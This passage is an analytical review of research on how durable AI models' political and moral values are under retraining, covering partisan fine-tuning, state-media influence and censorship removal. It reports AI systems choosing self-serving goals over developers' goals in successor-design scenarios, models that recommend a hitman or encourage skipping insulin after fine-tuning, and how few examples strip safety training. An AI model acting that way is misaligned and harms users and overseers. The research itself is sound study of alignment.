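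The models generally moved left on the Political Compass after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text. Most shifts were small, but left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. RoBERTa's average change on that axis was 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. Training RoBERTa on more text and for more passes did not push it to the extremes.

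Feng and colleagues suggest that the small shifts show how hard it is to change a bias learned in the original pretraining. The shifts could also be small because of the form of the training text. RoBERTa took the test by filling in the blank in sentences like "I ___ with this statement", and news articles give it little practice at that. Raw political posts caused the same problem in the PoliTune experiments.

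Some political differences remained after Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the partisan RoBERTa models to detect hate speech, using the same tens of thousands of labelled examples for each. The two left-trained models scored 89.9 and 89.8 per cent on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.8 and 88.0 for the right-trained ones. The right-trained models did slightly better on hate speech against white people. The models also tended to miss more misinformation from media on their own side. The gaps are small, but they show a political lean affecting a task not designed to express one.

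Ordinary pretraining data contain political text that no model developer chose for its politics. *State media control influences large language models* compared 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset taken from the web, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found that 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long stretches of wording with the articles, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

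To measure the effect, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, on up to 64,000 scripted articles, then gave every version the same instruction training in English. With only 6,400 articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that GPT-4o judged more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. General Chinese web text had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and a version trained on 64,000 general web documents both said it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

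The lean therefore survived later training, but that training was in another language and not designed to remove it. The experiment also resembles fine-tuning more than pretraining, because it used LoRA and 6,400 articles, which is fewer than the number of text snippets in any of Rozado's three GPT-3.5 datasets. The paper also warns that the model saw the articles after all its other pretraining text, and that later examples probably affect the weights more. The result could just as well be evidence that a small, late change can last.

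Commercial models get much more post-training, and they show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they picked the Chinese-language answer as more favourable 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent on other questions. The team then tested four models on 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, the models tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. This is only a correlation, but it would make sense if post-training was mostly in English and left opinions in other languages partly unchanged from pretraining.

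*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) investigates the source of the leftward lean in open models. All the training datasets examined leaned left, and their stances correlated strongly with the models' stances, both in most base models and after post-training. This is better evidence that the lean begins in pretraining than Rozado's inconclusive comparison of base and chat models. It doesn't show that the lean is hard to change, because the post-training data also leaned left and would have reinforced it.

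### Political stances during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' stances changed during post-training. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them at intervals with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o rated how much each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward a position.

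Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances quickly. Training Llama 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the probability was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. Training the same base model on Alpaca instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The results differed probably because 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

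Pretraining had evidently not made these models' stances on immigration hard to change. But base models often answer incoherently, so they may not have had much of a stance to begin with.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference tuning on standard datasets then did little to alter the stances, because the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style. However, in their own results, one method raised support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than Alpaca had. They also built 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite stances. Direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 0.53 when these pairs favoured the side the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only part of the way to the other side when they favoured that side. The older reinforcement learning method barely changed support, probably because it penalises any departure from the starting model.

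In other cases, ordinary preference tuning does change a model's values. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B, an open model, rose during supervised fine-tuning and then fell during preference tuning.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how hard it is to remove a political opinion from a model. They selected 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and trained base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on reworded copies of some of them. Eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from almost all Republican answers to almost all Democratic ones.

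A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all eleven back to an even balance, using mixtures with 40 to 60 per cent of answers from each side. Direct preference optimisation on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. A third method, GRPO, has the model write several answers and rewards the better ones. For some starting models, no mixture restored the balance when training included GRPO. This may be because a model that nearly always picks the same option gives GRPO few differences to reward.

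All these opinions came from post-training, but depending on the method, some were easy to remove and others remained after training on every mixture. With preference optimisation, the more partisan a model was, the more opposing answers it took to undo this. That conflicts with Ji and colleagues' finding, for sentiment and safety, that more thoroughly trained behaviour is easier to reverse.

### Values added before post-training

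The best test of whether early values persist comes from outside politics. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. They then had each model choose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the new model loyal to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own goals.

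The ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time on the main set of questions. A second model, for which about 1 per cent of the training text described AI systems behaving well in such situations, chose it 9 per cent of the time. All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, with a system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, while the second model's rate was still 9 per cent.

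Values from pretraining can therefore survive a lot of later training, but adding the text early made little difference. The rate after post-training was 13.2 per cent when the text was spread throughout pretraining, and 15.2 per cent when Tice and colleagues added about a tenth as much of it, only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training. Stories about badly behaved AI had a less lasting effect. A model that had read extra ones throughout pretraining ended up better behaved after post-training than the ordinary model, although adding such stories late could cause a lasting increase in bad choices. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences may be chance. The post-training also didn't train against the good behaviour, so the results don't show whether it would survive that. Only about 7 per cent of the post-training conversations and 10 per cent of the preference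 pairs concerned safety, mostly misuse by users, and the rest covered subjects such as science, general chat and following instructions.

Whether a value survives later training can depend heavily on the subject of that training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) gave models compassion for animals during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Further training on code preserved this value better than training on general helpfulness did, with a gap of 32 percentage points on an English test.

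The best support for the layered view comes from reward models, which score answers during preference tuning and which developers build from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models and found that their values differed according to the language model each was built from. For example, they differed in how much weight they gave to agency (roughly, individual achievement) relative to communion (roughly, ties to others). This difference was "surprisingly durable" when the team varied the source and amount of preference data. These are broad human values, though, not positions on political issues.

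### Origin as a guide to durability

Values from pretraining often outlast later training on other subjects, but there is much less evidence that they withstand training aimed directly at them. GPT-4.1's leftward lean may owe a lot to its pretraining text, yet 200 dry answers on economics were enough to reverse it. Values learned after pretraining can also be hard to remove, as Liu and colleagues showed with party opinions. DeepSeek-R1 shares its pretraining with DeepSeek-V3 but is far more heavily censored, so its censorship must also have come largely from later training. Companies needed tens or hundreds of thousands of examples for their attempts to remove it.

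Values learned early also usually have more text behind them, in more languages and on more subjects, and any of these differences could make them last longer. To isolate the effect of timing, a researcher would have to add the same amount of the same partisan text to the start of one model's pretraining and the end of another's post-training, then count how many opposing examples it takes to cancel the effect in each. Tice and colleagues came close to the first half of this experiment for AI behaviour, but nobody has done it for political opinions. For now, the method and content of retraining are a better guide to whether a political lean will survive than the stage at which the lean arose.

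## What cheap retraining shows about the depth of a model's values

Two hundred answers about economics were enough to shift GPT-4.1's opinions on subjects as distant as criminal justice, and Nous Research removed most of the Chinese state's framing from a Qwen model with one short training run. These results suggest a broader argument about the values that models pick up from human writing:

1. A little training reverses a model's political answers.
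2. If a little training can reverse a value, the model held that value shallowly.
3. Political values are typical of the values a model absorbs from human data.

Therefore, the values a model absorbs from human data run shallow.

The conclusion matters to anyone who hopes that a model trained on human writing has absorbed enough ordinary decency to stay good even if a careless or malicious person obtains its weights. All three premises can be disputed, and the argument depends heavily on what "shallow" means.

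### Five senses of depth

A value can be deep in at least five ways. Resistance to retraining is the least training a developer needs to reverse the value by targeting it directly. Persistence is how well the value survives everything else, such as later training on other subjects, storage at lower precision, or a user who argues back. Breadth is the range of subjects and languages in which the value shapes the model's answers. Origin is the stage of training at which the model acquired the value, and "deep" in this sense usually means early. Influence on action is how much the value affects what the model does, such as the code it writes or the purchases it makes for a user.

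A value can be deep in one of these senses and shallow in another. DeepSeek-R1's censorship came largely from later training, yet it covers several languages. Perplexity trained R1 1776 on tens of thousands of corrective examples, but the censorship came back in a compressed copy of that model. A model might also defend recycling in every conversation, however much a developer trained it not to, and still ignore packaging waste when it orders office supplies.

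Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, drew similar distinctions for facts. They measured "belief depth" by whether a model uses a newly taught fact in related tasks, whether it keeps asserting the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for true statements it had already learned. The first test covers breadth and influence on action, and the second is a form of persistence. The third is hard to adapt to values, because researchers have no agreed list of correct values for comparison.

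Retraining experiments measure cost to change directly. They are only indirect evidence about the other four.

### How small the training sets were

Most of the training sets behind these results are small, and some would fit in a pamphlet. For the largest recent set with public data, Nous collected 34,878 prompts and trained on 29,236 of the teacher model's answers (Razzaq 2026, *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*).

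| Model | What the training taught | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Left-leaning workplace advice | 50 |
| GPT-3 (PALMS) | Written positions on eight sensitive subjects | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Right-leaning economics | 200 |
| RightWingGPT (2023) | Right-wing opinions | 5,282 |
| Arete-27B | Answers without the Chinese state line | 29,236 |
| R1 1776 | Uncensored answers | 40,000 |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Uncensored answers | about 350,000 |

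The companies that removed Chinese censorship had a product to release and little reason to search for the smallest dataset that would work, so the sizes of their datasets are upper limits on the data needed. The table therefore doesn't show that Chinese censorship is hundreds of times harder to remove than a partisan lean is to install.

Even the upper limit for Arete is tiny compared with pretraining. Nous trained on 52.8 million tokens, which PyTorchKR's *Arete-27B* (2026) breaks down as about 26.4 million tokens seen twice. Alibaba gives a figure of about 36 trillion tokens for the pretraining of Qwen3, an earlier generation. If Qwen3.8-27B had a corpus of similar size, then

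52.8 million / 36 trillion ≈ 1.5 per million

At a steady rate, if the pretraining text took a year to process, Nous's data would take about 46 seconds.

If that ratio showed that a model's values are shallow, it would also show that nearly everything about an assistant is shallow. The LIMA dataset, which turned a base model into a usable assistant, contained less than one token for every million in the model's pretraining corpus, yet few people would say that a chat model answers questions only superficially. Fine-tuning and pretraining tokens also aren't equivalent, since later text tends to have more influence. It is more useful to compare the amount of training needed to change a model's values with the amount needed to change something else, such as a fact.

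### Changed answers and changed dispositions

Training could change a model's answers to questions like those on a test and leave its wider disposition alone.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* questions whether models have a stable disposition for retraining to change. Its researchers had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict the emoji for each tweet five times, with little randomness in the sampling. Predictions were inconsistent for more than half of the tweets, while answers to mathematics problems stayed highly consistent. But choosing an emoji is hardly a moral or political judgement, and several emojis can suit the same tweet. The result is a good reason to distrust a single changed answer, but it reveals little about an average over hundreds of answers. Nous had every model answer its 803 prompts five times, and the average fact scores barely varied between runs. With more randomness in the sampling,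 both Arete and the original Qwen scored slightly lower, but the gap between them stayed almost the same (0.64 points instead of 0.66).

A bigger gap in the evidence, as PyTorchKR points out, is that Nous wrote all its training and test prompts in English and has published no results for Chinese or Korean. A model can favour a country in one language and not in another. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave small open-weight models invented disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after it strayed into its airspace, and asked whose conduct was more justifiable. The chat model from the French company Mistral leaned against France in English and towards it in French. The size of that difference is uncertain, because in English the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only about 9 per cent. Still,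 Arete could have lost the state line in English and kept some of it in Chinese.

The training might also have changed a model's style more than its values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models confuse the two. It shows a model a user's choices in which a value and a style always occur together. For example, the user might always prefer formal answers that avoid harm to informal answers that promote justice. The test then swaps the pairing and has the model predict whether the user would follow the value or the style. On average, nine models followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and larger models did slightly worse. Similarly, a model trained on conservative economics written in dry academic prose could learn the style more than the values.

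But style can't explain all of the political results. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham and colleagues also tried system prompts that told the original GPT-4.1 to be a market-minded economist. The prompts changed its tone strongly but its ideology less coherently, whereas fine-tuning shifted its opinions on topics well beyond economics. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed a fairly broad disposition.

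Cheap retraining isn't evidence that the new disposition would survive pressure. To test this for false beliefs, Slocum and colleagues told retrained models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the new belief for four turns. Models that held a false belief only because of a prompt often gave it up, while retrained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it. Researchers could put a partisan model through the same debate. If it returned to its old politics after a few good objections, the training would have changed the model less than its questionnaire scores suggest.

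### A little training can change facts too

Cheap training can sometimes change even a model's firmest knowledge, so the fact that a value is cheap to reverse is weaker evidence that the model held it shallowly. Slocum and colleagues wrote 40,000 synthetic documents, including news articles and textbook passages, about a world in which one false claim was true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them with LoRA. One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350.

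The retrained model not only repeated the false oven temperature but also used it in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in estimates that depended on it only indirectly, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. By any ordinary standard, the original model had known the right temperature, since it had learned it from many recipes and could apply it. Either this knowledge was shallow, in which case much of what a model knows is shallow too, or a model can lose something deep through a comparatively small amount of training.

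Some facts are harder to replace. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, because the law contradicted too much else it had learned. Baking temperatures have fewer connections to other knowledge, so a model can learn a different one without contradicting what it already knows.

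Political positions may resemble baking temperatures in that a model can change them without revising much else it has learned. A model can move from supporting a wealth tax to opposing one without rejecting any arithmetic or history, because informed people hold both opinions. Approval of torturing children for fun, however, would conflict with almost everything the model had read about children, pain and blame. If this is right, some moral norms should be harder to change by training than political positions are. But Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual beliefs, so their results don't establish this.

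The experiments on facts also support the original argument. It took 40,000 documents to change a model's belief about one baking temperature, but only 200 answers to move GPT-4.1's opinions on ten subjects. The comparison is rough, since the experiments used different models and Slocum and colleagues wanted a belief that would hold up under questioning. But it suggests that changing a model's political position takes little data, even compared with changing other things it has learned.

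### A political axis and a position on it

A model can represent political divisions in great detail while its own position on them is easy to move. Suppose that the lean of its answer on topic i is

sᵢ = aᵢ · x + eᵢ

Here x is the model's general political position, aᵢ is how strongly its answers on topic i depend on that position, and eᵢ is whatever is specific to that topic. Learning the aᵢ takes an enormous amount of text, because the model has to learn which opinions tend to go together. But x is a single number, so if training on economics shifts it by δ, answers on every other topic shift by aᵢ · δ, even with no training examples on those topics.

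This is a simplification, though it roughly fits what happened to GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics shifted its answers on criminal justice a lot and its answers on jigsaw puzzles hardly at all. A single number can't describe all the results, because the model trained to write like a snobbish music professor moved right on some topics and left on others. A realistic version would need a position on each of several axes.

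A result from outside politics is consistent with this. Sun and colleagues predicted how preference tuning would change the values of the open model Olmo 3 7B without running the training. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two answers in each training pair, then compared these differences with directions in that activity associated with particular values. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.74. Much of the tuning seems to have moved the model along directions it already had.

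If a model's political opinions depend on a shared position, a few examples about one topic move them all. If the model had learned a separate opinion for every topic, a developer would have to retrain it on each one. A value that changes with little retraining therefore isn't necessarily narrow. In GPT-4.1, little retraining was needed to change the value across many subjects, probably because the value was broad.

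### Retraining a model that never saw the facts

A hypothetical experiment could compare two versions of Qwen3.8-27B. One would have its real pretraining, and the other would be pretrained without any documents about the 1989 crackdown, Charter 08, the detention of Uyghurs or the other subjects that Alibaba's model avoids. Both would then go through the same political training and learn to repeat the official account. Nous would retrain both on its 29,236 answers, then ask them about events that none of those answers mention.

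State framing should decrease in both versions, because a model can learn from examples to describe governments differently. But only the first version could state the facts, while the second would have to omit them or make them up. The training would have cost the same for both, and the difference in results would come entirely from what each model had learned before.

For the first version, then, the small amount of retraining needed is partly a sign of how much the model had absorbed and kept. The same applies to opinions. Models need the least retraining to move towards positions they already know thoroughly. A model that had never read a conservative argument about crime could still learn conservative economics from 200 answers, but that training would give it no basis for moving right on prison sentences. Somebody would have to teach it that as well.

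This undermines the inference that easily reversed values were learned shallowly, but another worry remains. A model that knows both sides of an argument in depth may not be firmly attached to either. Pretraining may give the model deep knowledge of what different people value while leaving its own default among those values easy to change.

The available evidence provides part of the imagined comparison. Training on general honesty data that contained no facts about China recovered many suppressed facts in earlier Qwen models, so those models had kept them. In Arete, by Razzaq's figures, the largest improvement came on freedom of expression, where Qwen had been most heavily censored. State framing there fell from 60 to 1 per cent, and the fact score rose from 0.89 to 2.44, more than twice the average rise, as one would expect if the training released suppressed knowledge. But Inkling's answers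 covered the same seven subjects as the test, so they may also have taught Arete some of the facts. A small version of the full experiment is feasible, since Tice and colleagues have pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed only in chosen documents.

### Whether political values are typical

The Chinese state line may be a poor example of a value absorbed from human data, because Alibaba seems to have added much of it afterwards. Bladon and Bent used their invented disputes to compare the base and chat versions of seven models from seven companies. For each dispute, they asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They analysed only the 31 scenarios in which most models' preferences reversed between the two questions, as they should. Six of the seven base models scored close to zero, meaning that they favoured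 neither side. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and the chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction you would expect from the company's home country, which could happen by chance about one time in eight. Of the four Chinese chat models, only Qwen ended up strongly favourable to China, and the other three finished near neutral or below it. Ozerov also found large differences among newer Chinese models. These are easier to explain by the companies' different choices than by the Chinese web text that the models probably share. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models might have leanings their test doesn't detect.

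The opposing evidence comes from pretraining text. *State media control influences large language models* reports that commercial models, given the first half of the phrases most distinctive of Chinese state media, could complete between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them, so the models were evidently trained on a lot of official text. The two findings are compatible if pretraining teaches a model the official account along with many others, and post-training determines which one it gives by default. If so, removing the default shows little about how firmly a model holds what it learned in pretraining.

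GPT-4.1's leftward lean is a better example of an absorbed value, but political values may still be unusual. Web text contains long, articulate arguments on both sides of taxation and immigration, but far fewer sincere arguments for betraying friends or poisoning strangers. A small dataset can move a model from one side of a balanced argument to the other, but it might fail where nearly all of the text supports the same side.

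Yet fine-tuning also shifts norms that most people share, whatever their politics. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o recommend a hitman to an unhappy wife. Seawell and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as ten harmful examples compromised a model's safety training, and even ordinary chat datasets weakened it. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 false, pseudoscientific answers about food safety, then gave it prompts from users with dangerous delusions. The model's score for how firmly it pushed back fell from 0.74 to 0.10. When one user described skipping insulin because they believed blocked chakras had caused their diabetes, the model encouraged the belief.

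These examples don't show that shared norms are as easy to move as political opinions. The model trained on false food advice also lost 16 percentage points on a school mathematics test, so the training had damaged it more generally. A version trained on accurate advice in the tone of a wellness magazine kept its mathematics performance, and its pushback fell only to 0.58. GPT-4o still avoided harmful answers to most of the test questions. A model's refusal to help with a crime comes mainly from post-training, so losing it is weak evidence about norms absorbed from books and web pages.

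Results showing that small datasets can change a model's values weaken the argument that those values are secure because almost nothing in the training corpus dissents from them. A model can learn how a cruel person talks from a corpus in which nobody defends cruelty, because novels, court reports and histories contain plenty of cruel people, almost always presented with disapproval. If a small dataset can make the model adopt one of these characters, the disapproval in the surrounding text may offer less protection than its volume suggests.

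### A thin layer, a rewritten policy or a choice of character

One view is that Chinese censorship is a thin layer, added late in training to a model that has already learned the censored facts. Arete is the best evidence for this, because its short training run hardly changed the model's abilities. Its score on Nous's Hermes Bench went from 65.77 to 65.60 per cent, and its score on a test of command-line work went from 67 to 70. The base version of Qwen 2.5 is neutral, which also supports the view that the censorship is added late.

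A habit trained in at the last stage isn't necessarily shallow, because that training can still affect every weight in the model, as it did when Nous retrained all of Qwen's language weights. Nous describes the state-aligned behaviour as "baked into the weights". It says it has addressed a potential root cause, but doesn't claim to have corrected every behaviour connected with Qwen's political outlook.

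Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning does not add a layer of values over a neutral model. It updates the same parameters that store the model's knowledge and skills, and the pretraining text already has norms and omissions, so there is no value-free model to recover. R1's censorship is a substantial part of how the model behaves, and developers can edit some of it. Lin describes it as "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence".

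Lin is right that removing censorship doesn't reveal a neutral model. Bladon and Bent's base models were neutral only in that they favoured neither country in a forced choice. The point about shared parameters is less decisive. A company could install the same censorship with LoRA, which adds a matrix BA to each original weight matrix W. Anyone with the adapter could subtract BA and get W back exactly, so the censorship would be detachable. But while the adapter was in place, the model could be as heavily censored as one retrained in full. Whether a change is detachable depends on how the developer made it and who kept the original weights, and neither determines how strongly the change affects the model's answers.

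On the persona view, fine-tuning selects a character, and the model's values are that character's. Those values can be broad and coherent even though switching characters takes few examples. Graham and colleagues found some support for this view when they read their models' answers. The model trained on right-leaning economics would discuss race science when a prompt presented it academically, but it resisted conspiracy theories. The model trained on pseudoscience accepted almost any claim that challenged the mainstream, from the left or the right. We would expect these inconsistencies from two different kinds of person, and they are hard to place on one political scale. However, the observations are informal, and Graham and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism.

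### Values as a safeguard when someone else holds the weights

The three views differ on where a model's values are, but none gives much reason to hope that absorbed values would restrain a determined owner. If post-training is a thin layer, better values may well survive underneath it. But the layer largely determines what the model writes, and anyone with the weights can add another one. The values underneath don't protect users unless they affect the model's answers.

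Lin argues that no part of a model shields its absorbed values from later training. Each developer starts with the previous developer's norms and rewrites some of them, so the model's values depend on who controls post-training and deployment.

The persona view gives slightly more reason for hope. Pretraining guarantees that a decent character is available, but not that an owner will choose it. But if values come in bundles, an owner who wants an assistant that cheats customers and is loyal to the company may get one that cheats the company too. That would give even selfish owners a reason to keep their models honest. This protection is weak, because a careful owner might confine dishonesty to one task by giving the model an innocent reason for it, as the requests for teaching code did in the experiment on GPT-4o.

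Albergotti argues that if censorship is easy to strip away, other guardrails are too, and concludes that regulators should expect powerful models with few restrictions. Microsoft's version of R1 showed that removing censorship doesn't automatically remove other guardrails, but an owner can use similar methods against either. Albergotti's conclusion depends only on values being cheap to change, so it would still hold if absorbed values turned out to be deep in the other four senses.

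Absorbed values could still matter when a model's owner isn't trying to change them, which is probably true of most companies that fine-tune a model. In these cases, depth means persisting through training for other purposes, and whether a value persists depends on what the owner trains for. In the animal-compassion experiment by Seawell and colleagues, the model scored 60.2 per cent on 30 English questions before fine-tuning. It scored 65.2 after training on programming, a difference that could be chance, but 35.7 after training on general helpfulness, although neither kind of training aimed to make it care less about animals. A company that turned the same base into a general assistant rather than a coding tool would have lost much of the value without noticing.
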